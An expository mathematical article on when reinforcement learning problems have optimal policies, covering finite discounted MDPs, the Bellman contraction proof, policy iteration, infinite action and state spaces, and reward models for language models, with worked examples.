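# Whether reward maximisation problems have optimal solutions: an assumption in reinforcement learning theory

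## What it means for a reward maximisation problem to have a solution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards. Researchers usually pose the task as a maximisation problem, in which the goal is to find the available policy, or rule for acting, that collects the most reward on average. They call this the optimal policy, write it π*, and then prove that some algorithm converges to it or measure how far another policy falls short of it. Such work assumes that π* exists. It does for a large and familiar class of problems, but for others every policy has a better one, so there is no optimal policy.

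The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. It is called "Markov" because transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each situation. A stationary policy depends only on the current state.

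Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses a small example about an engine. The engine is either good or worn, and each period its owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good engine earns 1 and leaves it worn half the time. Keeping a worn engine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing costs 0.5 in either state and always yields a good engine. The owner's return is the sum of all the rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 (here 0.9). The value of a policy from a state, V^π(s), is its expected return from there. Keeping a worn engine forever, for example, is worth 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The owner has four stationary policies that do not randomise:

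| Policy | Value from good | Value from worn |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 3.45 | 2.00 |
| Keep if good, replace if worn | 5.34 | 4.31 |
| Replace if good, keep if worn | −5.00 | 2.00 |
| Always replace | −5.00 | −5.00 |

Rawat gives the values in the second row, and the rest follow from the same arithmetic. Among the policies in the table, replacing only worn engines is best from both states. The table leaves out the infinitely many policies that choose at random or depend on the engine's history, so it does not prove on its own that this policy is optimal. A theorem about finite MDPs shows that none of those policies does better.

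### Supremum and maximum

A finite list of numbers always has a largest member, but an infinite set may not, even if it is bounded. Rawat illustrates this with the reward f(a) = a, where the available actions are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. For any action a, the number halfway between a and 1 is also available and gives a higher reward: 0.995 is better than 0.99, and 0.9975 is better still. The supremum (least upper bound) of the rewards is 1, but no action gives a reward of 1, so there is no maximum. If 1 were included in the set of actions, the maximum would be 1.

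This becomes an MDP if the same choice is repeated forever in a single state. With γ = 0.9, playing a at every step is worth 10a, and the supremum over policies is 10. No policy, however complex, reaches 10, because the reward at each step is less than 1. The MDP therefore has no optimal policy, even though its rewards are bounded, its discounting is standard and it has only one state.

The optimal value of a state is the supremum V*(s) = sup V^π(s) over all allowed policies. An optimal policy is one that attains it, V^π(s) = V*(s), from every starting state unless stated otherwise. An ε-optimal policy comes within ε of it, so that V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε. In the one-state problem, playing 0.999 forever is worth 9.99, which makes it 0.01-optimal. For any single starting state with a finite V*(s), the definition of a supremum guarantees that an ε-optimal policy exists for every ε > 0. It does not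 guarantee an optimal policy, which is the case ε = 0. V* can therefore be a well-defined function without being the value of any policy, as Ye (2026) states explicitly in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*.

### What the claim depends on

Whether an optimal policy exists depends partly on which policies are allowed. A neural network that chooses from a fixed list of actions normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive probabilities. In a problem with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, a softmax policy takes the better action with some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, so its expected reward is p. As with the open interval, no softmax policy is optimal, even though there are only two actions, because p can always be closer to 1. If the allowed class also includes the policy that always takes the better action, the problem has a solution.

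Enlarging the class of policies can also matter. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues work with stationary policies and justify this by noting that a policy with access to the whole history could do no better. That is a theorem about particular settings, and other settings need their own proof.

Whether a problem has an optimal policy also depends on the criterion. Suppose someone owns a bottle of wine, may open it in any year n = 1, 2, 3, …, and gets a pleasure of 1 − 1/n when they do. If the criterion is total reward without discounting, waiting another year is always better, but never opening the bottle gives a reward of 0. The supremum is 1 and no policy attains it. If each year's delay multiplies the pleasure by 0.9, the best policy is to open the bottle in year 4, for a value of about 0.49. If the criterion is average reward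 per step as the horizon grows, a single drink averages out to zero, so every policy is optimal, including never opening the bottle.

Many policies are often optimal under average reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small MDP in which every policy is average-optimal but only one choice is Blackwell-optimal (optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1). The average can also fail to converge. Belomestny and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every policy's state distribution converges, at a uniform geometric rate, to a unique long-run distribution.

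A policy that is best from one starting state may be poor from another. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives an example with exactly two allowed policies, each better than the other from some states, so neither is optimal. A similar conflict arises when a decision maker cannot tell apart two states that have different best actions. The book proves that no such conflict between starting states can arise in an MDP as it defines one, with finitely many policies.

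*Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) uses "uniformly" only for policies that are optimal or ε-optimal from every state, and warns that other authors use different names for the same distinction.

When each starting state has a near-optimal policy, there is often a single policy that is near-optimal from all of them. *Killed Markov Decision Processes on Finite Time Interval for Countable Models* (2013) combines ε-optimal policies for each starting state into one that is ε-optimal from every state. *On Convergence of Value Iteration* (2014), which minimises total cost, constructs such a policy when the optimal cost is nonnegative. The policy may lose ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second, and so on, so the total loss is at most ε. This policy changes with time. For exact optimality, the same paper assumes that each state has an optimal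 policy of its own. Then in every state some action attains the one-step minimum, and a stationary policy built from such actions is optimal from every state. This assumption fails in the open-interval example.

### Existence and five neighbouring claims

A reward maximisation problem that has a solution has at least one optimal policy and may have several, although the phrase "the optimal policy" suggests only one. In Rawat's example, three actions have rewards 3, 5 and 5. Both actions with reward 5 are optimal, and so is any way of randomising between them.

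Proving that a maximum exists does not give a formula for it. The reward a·cos(a) has a maximum on the closed interval from 0 to 1, because a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval always does. Solving cos(a) = a·sin(a) numerically places it near a = 0.86. Conversely, someone can write down a formula for an optimum and only later notice that one of its terms is infinite.

An optimal policy can exist but be infeasible to compute. The board game Go has about 10^170 positions, by Ye's figure, and at most a few hundred legal moves in each. Against a fixed opponent this is a finite problem and an optimal policy exists, but nobody can calculate the best move in every position. Algorithms usually produce a near-optimal policy with an error bound. Belomestny and colleagues cite one such bound for discounted problems. If an estimate of the optimal action values is off by at most ε, then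 acting greedily on it (always taking the action with the highest estimated value) loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the estimates can reduce the value by as much as 0.2.

Learning an optimal policy is harder than calculating one, because a learner must find out the rewards and transitions from experience. If it works from a fixed log in which nobody ever replaced a worn engine, it cannot tell from the log alone what replacing one would have earned. The optimal policy for the engine still exists. Rawat stresses that "identified", "estimated", "learned" and "computed" mean different things, and warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on suboptimal policies without any sign that they have done so.

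An optimal policy maximises the reward that someone wrote down, which may not be what they wanted. If the engine's reward leaves out the danger of a breakdown, the policy in the second row of the table is still optimal for that reward. Some goals cannot be captured by any reward of the usual form. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report a result by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function can represent a designer's preferences over outcomes if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires the designer to be able to rank every pair of outcomes. If a designer finds two outcomes incomparable, no reward function can represent their preferences, so results about whether a maximum exists do not apply to their goal.

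### How current texts state the assumption

Abel and colleagues also state the assumption in its broadest form. They write that every MDP has at least one deterministic, optimal, stationary policy, and later call it well established that every MDP has an optimal deterministic policy. They don't limit either claim to MDPs with finite sets or discounting. Both claims are correct if "MDP" means a finite, discounted MDP, as it does for many in the field. Taken literally, they are too broad, because the one-state problem with actions in the open interval is an MDP and has no optimal policy. It would be unfair to make much of this, since theirs is a position paper about the field's habits rather than about whether optimal policies exist, and one of its open questions is how to think about learning when no optimal solution can be found.

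Rawat is more careful. The survey's appendix defines an MDP with finitely many states, finitely many actions and a discount factor below 1 before stating that an optimal policy always exists and may be deterministic. Rawat also writes "max" where the action set is finite, and "sup" where the actions form a continuum or where the statement should not assume that the bound is attained.

Belomestny and colleagues write that "if an optimal policy exists, there exists a deterministic optimal policy". In the next sentence they add that an optimal policy does exist when the states are discrete and the actions finite. Earlier in the chapter they have already assumed that both sets are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The "if" therefore separates a theorem about existence from one about determinism, and doesn't express doubt that an optimal policy exists in this setting. They are less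 precise in their opening pages, where they write that an optimal stationary policy always exists before they have imposed those assumptions, although they have said that most of the survey concerns finite problems.

Of these texts, Ye allows the most general action sets (finite, countable or part of a Euclidean space) and therefore examines whether an optimal policy exists. A policy that is greedy for V* exists if and only if, in every state, some available action attains the supremum of immediate reward plus discounted future value. Ye gives two sufficient conditions: the action set is finite, or it is compact (closed and bounded, in Euclidean space) and the quantity to maximise is continuous in the action. An open interval meets neither condition, because it is infinite and not compact.

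### Language models as policies

Much of the current interest in reward maximisation comes from training language models. Here the prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and the model, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response, is the policy. If each prompt gets one response and the response has no effect on later prompts, every prompt is a separate one-step problem and discounting is irrelevant. With a finite vocabulary, the number of possible responses is finite if their length is capped and infinite otherwise.

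Developers can rarely write down the reward in such a problem. Instead, they show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a function r(x, y), usually a neural network, to the answers. This function is the reward model. Fitting it is also an optimisation problem, so the question of whether a solution exists arises even before anyone trains a policy.

Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to connect comparisons with rewards. It assumes that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, while y₁ is preferred with probability about 0.73 if its reward is higher by 1, and about 0.88 if it is higher by 2. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't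 change it. Since σ is always strictly between 0 and 1, no finite difference in reward makes a preference certain.

Training against a reward model starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is a language model that already writes fluent text. Developers keep a copy of π_ref and penalise the trained policy for moving away from it, because a reward model can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in its training data.

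The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over responses of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when the trained policy gives positive probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. Training maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β > 0 is the strength of the penalty. The penalty can change whether a maximum exists. In the earlier example of a softmax policy with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 0, suppose the reference policy chooses each action with probability one half. Without a penalty the best p is 1, which the softmax never reaches. With β = 1 the best p is about 0.73, which a softmax policy can reach.

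## Why finite Markov decision processes always have an optimal policy

An optimal policy provably exists when a Markov decision process has finitely many states, finitely many actions and a discount factor below 1. In that setting, at least one deterministic stationary policy has a value, from every starting state, at least as high as that of any other policy, including those that randomise or use the whole history.

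A deterministic stationary policy assigns one action to each state, so |S| states and |A| actions allow |A|^|S| such policies, or four in the engine example. Because this number is finite, for any given starting state one of these policies must be the best of them. But this does not show that the same policy is best from every state, since one might be best when the engine starts out good and another when it starts out worn. It also does not rule out a better policy of another kind, such as replacing every third engine that wears out and tossing a coin to decide about the rest.

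### An example with two states

Suppose an agent in state A can stay, for a reward of 1 per step, or move to state B, for a reward of 0. In B it can only stay, for a reward of 2 per step. Staying in A forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ). Moving immediately gives 0 on the first step and 2 on every later step, for a discounted return of 2γ/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, the return is 10 for staying in A, 18 for moving, and 20 for starting in B. When γ = 0.5, staying in A and moving both return 2, and when γ is lower, staying is better.

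The tie at γ = 0.5 produces two optimal deterministic stationary policies and infinitely many optimal policies of other kinds. For instance, staying for n steps and then moving earns 2(1 − 2^(−n)) before the move and 2 × 2^(−n) after it, which adds up to the same optimal value, 2, for every n. A tiny change in either reward would break the tie.

### The proof

The proof uses the Bellman optimality operator, written 𝓑 here. It takes a function V that gives each state a number and returns another such function:

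(𝓑V)(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)], where the sum runs over the next states s′.

If an agent receives a prize V(s′) for landing in s′, then (𝓑V)(s) is the highest expected sum of reward and discounted prize it can get by taking one step from s. In the two-state example, (𝓑V)(A) is the larger of 1 + γV(A) and γV(B), and (𝓑V)(B) is 2 + γV(B).

Applying 𝓑 to two functions V and W brings them closer together. Let ‖V − W‖ be the largest gap between V(s) and W(s) over all states. Pick a state s, suppose (𝓑V)(s) is the larger of the two new values, and let a be an action that attains the maximum for V. The maximum for W is at least what the same action a would give. So (𝓑V)(s) − (𝓑W)(s) is at most the difference between the two brackets at a. The reward r(s, a) cancels, which leaves γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)(V(s′) − W(s′)). This is γ times a weighted average of gaps, and none of those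 gaps exceeds ‖V − W‖. If (𝓑W)(s) is the larger, the same argument works with V and W exchanged. Hence

‖𝓑V − 𝓑W‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction with factor γ. Belomestny and colleagues give the calculation for the simpler operator for one fixed policy. With the maximum, the calculation needs only one more step, which is to compare both brackets at the same action.

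Applying 𝓑 repeatedly from V₀ = 0 gives a sequence of functions V₀, V₁, V₂, …. Each change is at most γ times the one before, so the changes add up to a finite amount and the sequence converges. Its limit U is a fixed point, meaning that U = 𝓑U. There is only one, because if U and W were both fixed points, the contraction would give ‖U − W‖ ≤ γ‖U − W‖, and γ < 1, so the distance between them must be zero. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem applied to 𝓑. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, the values for (A, B) start at (0, 0), (1, 2), (1.9, 3.8), (3.42, 5.42) and converge to (18, 20). After n rounds, for n ≥ 3, both values are exactly 20 × 0.9^n below their limits.

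So far nothing connects U with what any policy earns. Take any policy at all, and suppose that at time t it has reached state s_t after some history. Because U = 𝓑U, no action can make the immediate reward plus γ times the expected U of the next state larger than U(s_t). Randomising gives a weighted average of the actions' results, which can't exceed the best of them. The history doesn't help either, because the reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Multiplying the inequality at time t by γ^t and adding up the first n of them cancels all the intermediate terms:

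E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1)] ≤ U(s₀) − γ^n E[U(s_n)].

As n grows the last term goes to zero, so the policy's value from s₀ is at most U(s₀).

A greedy policy reaches this bound. Each time it visits a state s, it takes the same action, one that attains the maximum in (𝓑U)(s). Every inequality in the previous paragraph then becomes an equality, so the policy's value is U(s₀) from every starting state s₀. Since no policy exceeds U, U is the optimal value function V* and the greedy policy is optimal.

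The same calculation shows how much value a wrong action loses. At γ = 0.9, staying in A for one step and then acting optimally is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is 0.8 below the optimum. Staying forever repeats that loss at every step, for a discounted total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Its value is therefore 18 − 8 = 10, which matches the earlier result.

### Arguments that begin with an optimal policy

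In the proof, finding U has to come before any claim about π*. Many presentations instead derive V* = 𝓑V* by supposing that an optimal policy could be improved and reaching a contradiction. This shows only what an optimal policy must look like if one exists. Belomestny and colleagues argue this way, but their argument isn't circular because they first cite Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs for existence.

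*On the existence of optimal policy* (Xuan, 2018), a short blog post, covers how to prove that one policy attains the maximum from all states simultaneously. Its outline follows Puterman and contains most of the proof above. However, it derives the optimality equation from the value of an optimal policy, then uses that step to show that a fixed point is no larger than V*, which assumes part of what it sets out to prove. This can be fixed briefly, because the greedy policy's value is the fixed point and no policy's value can exceed the supremum.

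The equation can also be used to check whether a given policy is optimal. Belomestny and colleagues prove that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal if and only if its value function satisfies V = 𝓑V. In the engine example, the policy of keeping a good engine and replacing a worn one has value 5.34 starting from a good engine and 4.31 starting from a worn one. Replacing a good engine once and then returning to this policy would have value −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31, less than 5.34. Keeping a worn engine for one period and then returning to the policy would have value 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, less than 4.31. These two comparisons are enough to show that no policy of any kind does better, including the coin-tossing ones.

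### Where the proof uses its assumptions

| Line of the proof | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Some action attains the maximum in 𝓑V | Finitely many actions |
| ‖V − W‖ is finite for the functions in the proof | Bounded rewards and discounting |
| Applying 𝓑 shrinks distances | Discounting (γ < 1) |
| Repeated application converges to a unique fixed point | Discounting (γ < 1) |
| γ^n E[U(s_n)] goes to zero | Discounting, and a bounded U |
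| The greedy policy has an action to take in every state | Finitely many actions |

The right-hand column doesn't list the assumption of finitely many states because it matters only for bounding the rewards: finitely many states and actions give finitely many rewards, which must be bounded. If the set of states is countably infinite but the rewards are bounded and the set of actions is finite, the same proof works with the largest gap replaced by the supremum of the gaps. Xuan states the problem in this form.

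The discounting assumption is harder to remove. Adding a constant c to every V(s) adds γc to every (𝓑V)(s). At γ = 1, applying 𝓑 therefore leaves V and V + c as far apart as before, so 𝓑 is not a contraction and problems without discounting need other arguments. With infinitely many actions, replacing the maximum with a supremum preserves the contraction, the fixed point and the upper bound, but there may be no greedy action, as when the actions form an open interval.

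The proof also gives an algorithm, called value iteration. Belomestny and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the starting values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the error in the values after k rounds is at most γ^k/(1 − γ). This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after 917 at γ = 0.99.

### A second route, through policy improvement

Unlike the contraction proof, another argument depends on the number of policies. It uses a procedure that Belomestny and colleagues describe as policy iteration. The procedure starts with any deterministic stationary policy and calculates its value from every state. Wherever taking some action and then following the old policy would be worth more than following the old policy throughout, the procedure switches to the best such action. It then repeats these steps with the new policy.

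Switching to better actions can't lower the value from any starting state, because the new policy gains each time it visits a state where the action changed and acts as before everywhere else. The action in each state can be chosen separately, so raising the value from one starting state never requires lowering it from another. Actions can't be chosen separately when a problem allows only certain combinations of them, as in the earlier example with just two permitted policies.

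Every round that changes the policy raises its value from at least one state, so no policy can come up twice. There are only |A|^|S| policies, so the procedure must stop. It stops when no single switch helps, which means that V = 𝓑V, and the upper bound from the first proof then shows that the final policy is optimal. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, suppose the initial policy stays in A, which gives A a value of 10. Moving would be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the first round switches to moving. Staying one more step before moving would be worth only 17.2, so the procedure stops there.

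### Problems that end after a fixed number of steps

With a fixed horizon, the existence proof needs neither discounting nor a fixed point. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, gives the recurrence that solves such problems. In the notation used here it is

f_N(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) f_(N−1)(s′)],

where f_N(s) is the most that anyone can expect to earn from state s with N steps left, and f₀ is any reward for the final state. The calculation, known as backward induction, starts at the last step and works towards the present. If f_(N−1) is correct, then no choice with N steps left can do better than the maximum on the right, and an action that attains it does exactly that well. Repeating this for each N proves that the resulting policy is optimal from every state.

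The optimal action may now depend on how much time is left. Suppose the engine's owner will close the business after a few periods, and ignore discounting:

| Periods left | Value if good | Value if worn | Best choice if worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Keep |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.50 | Replace |
| 3 | 2.05 | 1.10 | Replace |

In the last period, the owner keeps a worn engine because a new one would come too late to earn anything. With two periods left, the owner replaces it, because paying 0.5 to earn 1 in the last period is better than earning 0.4 in total by keeping it. With three periods left, an owner with a worn engine can expect 1.10 from the policy in the table. The best deterministic stationary policy replaces every worn engine and earns only 0.75, because it sometimes replaces one in the final period. Randomised stationary policies also earn less than 1.10, because they can't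 be certain to replace a worn engine in the first period and certain to keep it in the last. If the state includes the number of periods left, the optimal policy becomes stationary.

Ye gives two alternative conditions for discounted problems: either there are finitely many actions, or the set of actions is compact and the rewards and transition probabilities are continuous. Bellman's conditions for the maximum in the recurrence to exist are essentially the same.

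### Who proved it

The contraction argument is older than the name "Markov decision process". Shapley (1953) used it in *Stochastic Games*, which studied two players with opposed interests who move between states in a game that has some chance of ending at each step. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) reconstruct the proof. If the chance of stopping is always at least s, the relevant operator is a contraction with factor 1 − s, so it has a unique fixed point. This fixed point gives the value of the game from each state, and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

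Ending a game with probability 1 − γ at each step has the same effect on expected rewards as discounting by γ. If the second player has only one possible move, the game is an MDP. The discounted theorem is therefore a special case of Shapley's, except that a single decision maker never needs to randomise, whereas a player in a game may need to so that the opponent can't predict the next move.

Bellman's 1957 paper, which came out of an equipment replacement problem, does not use discounting. Bellman studies how f_N, the best total reward over N steps, grows with N. He shows that if every transition probability stays above some positive number and the rewards meet a mild positivity condition, f_N grows in proportion to N, at the same rate from every state. This result is more relevant to average reward than to the theorem proved here.

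Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, states the problem in its modern form, with finitely many states, finitely many actions and a discount factor β below 1. Blackwell credits Ronald Howard's book with solving it, and treats the harder case β = 1 as a limit of discounted problems. Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, observes that the usual method of policy improvement seems to assume that an optimal policy repeats the same decision rule at every step. Ogawara notes that Blackwell's theorems easily prove this for discount factors below 1.

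## Discounted problems with infinitely many actions or states

With infinitely many actions, the contraction proof fails if some state has no best action. Existence theorems for infinite problems usually rule this out using the fact that an upper semicontinuous function on a compact set attains its supremum.

### Compact sets and upper semicontinuous functions

A set of actions is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to an action in the set. For sets of real numbers or vectors, this means that the set is closed and bounded. A function f is upper semicontinuous if f(a) ≥ lim sup f(a_n) whenever a_n converges to a, so its value may jump up at the limit but not drop.

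The proof starts with actions a₁, a₂, … whose values approach the supremum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to an action a in the set. By upper semicontinuity, f(a) is at least the supremum, so it equals the supremum.

Suppose a bidder values a painting at 15 and knows that the only rival has bid 10. The bidder may offer any amount a from 0 to 15 and pays only on winning. If the rival wins ties, an offer above 10 earns 15 − a and any other offer earns 0. The supremum is 5, but no offer earns it, since any winning offer could be a little lower and still win. The set of offers is compact, but the payoff drops from almost 5 to 0 as the offer falls to 10. If the bidder wins ties instead, an offer of exactly 10 earns 5 and is optimal. The payoff is still discontinuous at 10, so Ye's condition, which requires continuity, does not apply. But the payoff is now upper semicontinuous, which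 is enough to guarantee a maximum on a compact set.

Suppose the action can be any number a ≥ 0 and earns a/(1 + a). This reward is continuous, but no action attains its supremum of 1, because the set of actions is unbounded and therefore not compact. Continuity and compactness are sufficient for a maximum to exist, but not necessary. For example, −a² has its maximum at a = 0 even if a can be any real number.

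In a problem with several steps, the value of an action includes later rewards, so whether an optimal action exists can also depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose an agent picks a number a from 0 to 1 and earns no immediate reward. If a > 0, the agent lands in a state worth 1 with probability 1 − a and otherwise in a state worth 0. If a = 0, the agent always lands in the state worth 0. The value of any a > 0 is γ(1 − a), so the supremum is γ and no action attains it. This happens because the transition probabilities jump at a = 0, even though the set of actions is compact and the immediate reward is constant.

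### A theorem that allows unbounded rewards

Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, give conditions that exclude all of these failures. Their states and actions may form a finite list, a region of Euclidean space or something more general. The agent starts from a given probability distribution over states and maximises expected discounted reward. There may also be constraints, each of which requires some other discounted total to stay above a set level. Theorem 1 of the paper states that an optimal stationary policy exists, possibly a randomised one, if some policy satisfies the constraints with a return above −∞, the rewards meet two growth conditions, and the problem fits one column of this table:

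| | Weak continuity | Setwise continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Compact set in each state, and actions available in a sequence of states do not disappear in the limit | Compact set in each state |
| Transitions | The expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state is continuous in state and action | The probability of landing in any given (Borel) set is continuous in the action |
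| Rewards | Upper semicontinuous in state and action | Upper semicontinuous in the action |

The two columns suit different problems. If an agent moves from s to exactly s + a, a small change in the action shifts where it lands only slightly, so the transitions are weakly continuous. They are not setwise continuous, because the probability of landing exactly on 0 jumps from 0 to 1 when a reaches −s. Adding noise with a smooth density removes that jump. The setwise version doesn't require continuity in the state, so rewards and transitions may change abruptly when the state crosses a threshold.

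The growth conditions use a function w(s) ≥ 1 that no reward in state s exceeds. Condition (2) in the paper, which concerns late rewards, requires the expected discounted total of w from step n onwards to go to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for all policies. Condition (3), which concerns unlikely rewards, requires that at each fixed step, the part of the expectation of w that comes from values of at least l goes to zero as l grows, again at a rate that holds for all policies. If rewards are bounded above, w can be a constant, and both conditions then hold.

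Condition (2) rules out problems in which waiting is always better. In the earlier wine example, with discounting by 0.9 a year, the best time to open the bottle was year 4. Suppose instead that the wine improves fast enough to cancel the discounting, so that opening it in year n gives a pleasure of (1 − 1/n)/0.9^n, with a discounted value of 1 − 1/n. Waiting another year always increases this value, so no policy attains the supremum of 1. The owner has only two actions, open and wait, so even a finite set of actions does not guarantee an optimal policy when rewards are unbounded.

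Condition (2) holds if there is a number δ with γδ < 1 such that the expected value of w at the next state is never more than δ·w(s). The wine example narrowly fails, because w has to grow by a factor of at least 1/0.9 a year in the long run.

Feinberg and colleagues apply this test to a model of economic growth. An agent with stock s consumes an amount a, which leaves a stock of √(s − a) for the next period. The reward for consuming a is a − 1/a, which is unbounded in both directions. With w(s) = s + c, the next value of w is at most √s + c. Since √s is at most s + 1/4, w grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(4c). For any discount factor below 1, a large enough c passes the test. At γ = 0.9, c = 3 gives 0.9 × 1.083 = 0.975.

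The proof applies the fact about maxima to all policies together. Each policy determines a probability distribution over histories of states and actions, and the conditions on actions and transitions make the set of these distributions compact. Feinberg and colleagues then show that the expected return is an upper semicontinuous function of the distribution. For nonnegative rewards, they cut off the return after N steps, cap each reward at l, and let N and l grow. Conditions (2) and (3) keep the error from the cutoff and the cap small for all policies at once. A maximum therefore exists, but the policy that attains it may depend on the whole history. The last step replaces this policy with a stationary one that has the same expected discounted number of visits to each set of state–action pairs, and hence the same return.

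Constraints can make randomising necessary. Suppose there is one state with two actions, one that earns 1 and pollutes and one that earns nothing and is clean. If total discounted pollution can be at most half of what always polluting would produce, the best stationary policy takes each action half the time. A deterministic stationary policy that meets this limit earns nothing. Feinberg and colleagues show that, with m constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomises among at most m + 1 deterministic ones.

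They also describe a problem in which randomising is unnecessary despite a constraint. It resembles the engine example, but wear and the amount of repair can each be any number from 0 to 1. The company minimises repair costs subject to a limit on discounted wear. Some deterministic stationary policy is optimal if the next level of wear has a density that varies continuously with the amount of repair, and the initial level is random with no single value having positive probability.

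### A small chance of a large reward

Example 4 in the same paper shows why the theorem needs condition (3). The agent chooses once, from the actions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This set is compact because it includes 0, the limit of the others. Action 1/n leads with probability q_n to a state with reward n, and otherwise to a state with reward 1. Action 0 always leads to the state with reward 1. All later rewards are 0.

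The payment comes one step after the choice, so action 1/n is worth γ(1 − q_n + n·q_n) and action 0 is worth γ. The table gives these values as multiples of γ for two choices of q_n:

| Action | q_n = 1/n | q_n = 1/2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.19 |
| 1/10 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| 1/100 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When q_n = 1/n, action 1/n has value γ(2 − 1/n). These values increase towards 2γ but never reach it, and randomising over actions doesn't reach it either. The actions converge to action 0, which has value only γ.

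The problem meets every condition of the theorem except (3). The transitions are continuous because, as n grows, the probability of reaching the state with reward 1 approaches 1, its probability under action 0. Condition (2) holds because no reward is available after the second step. Condition (3) fails because a reward of n with probability 1/n adds 1 to the expected reward, however large n is. Action 0 lacks this contribution, so the value drops suddenly in the limit. A lower discount factor would not prevent the drop, since it would reduce all the values in the same proportion.

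When q_n = 1/2^n, the large reward contributes n/2^n, which goes to zero as n grows. Action 1/n is worth γ(1 + (n − 1)/2^n), and actions 1/2 and 1/3 both attain the maximum of 5γ/4. Feinberg and colleagues note that any probabilities for which n·q_n goes to zero would also work.

Large losses don't cause this problem. If state n gives reward −n instead of n, and q_n = 1/n, then action 1/n is worth −γ/n while action 0 is still worth γ. The value jumps up in the limit, and action 0 is optimal. This is why w only has to bound the rewards from above, and why learned rewards with no upper bound need separate treatment.

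### Choosing best actions across uncountably many states

When there are uncountably many states, choosing a best action in every state may not give an optimal policy. The expected return is an integral over states, which makes sense only if the policy is measurable. Measurability is usually defined using Borel sets, which for real numbers are the sets built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A policy is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set of actions, the states in which it picks an action from that set also form a Borel set. Measurable selection theorems give conditions under which there is a measurable policy that picks best, or nearly best, actions.

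Bertsekas and Shreve note in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming* that some Borel sets in the unit square have projections onto an axis that are not Borel. Any such set B gives a one-step problem with no optimal Borel policy. The state x and the action y are numbers from 0 to 1, and the reward is 1 if (x, y) is in B and 0 otherwise. Let D be the projection of B, which is the set of states where some action earns 1. Every state has a best action, which earns 1 in D and 0 elsewhere, so an optimal policy would earn 1 in exactly the states in D. No Borel policy can do this, because the states where a Borel policy earns 1 form a Borel set and D is not Borel. The same argument rules out a Borel policy that comes within 1/2 of the optimum in every state.

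In this example the optimal value function is not Borel measurable either. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019) warn more generally, in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, that a value function can be well defined without being measurable. In a longer problem the lack of measurability would be a further obstacle, because each step's calculation takes an expectation of the next step's value function.

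The size of the action set makes a difference. The standard results for discounted problems with bounded, Borel measurable rewards go back to Blackwell's *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965):

| Set of actions | Stationary Borel policy that exists |
|---|---|
| Finite | Optimal from every state |
| Countably infinite | ε-optimal from every state, for any ε > 0 |
| Uncountable | ε-optimal from almost every state, for any ε > 0 and any given distribution p of starting states |

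The first two rows need only a small addition to the contraction proof. The supremum of countably many Borel functions is Borel, so every round of value iteration produces a Borel function, and the limit V* is also Borel. If there are finitely many actions, we list them in a fixed order and the policy takes the first one that attains the maximum. The states in which it takes any particular action form a Borel set, so the policy is measurable. If there are infinitely many actions, the policy takes the first one in the list that comes within ε(1 − γ) of the supremum. It loses at most that much at each step, for a discounted total of at most ε.

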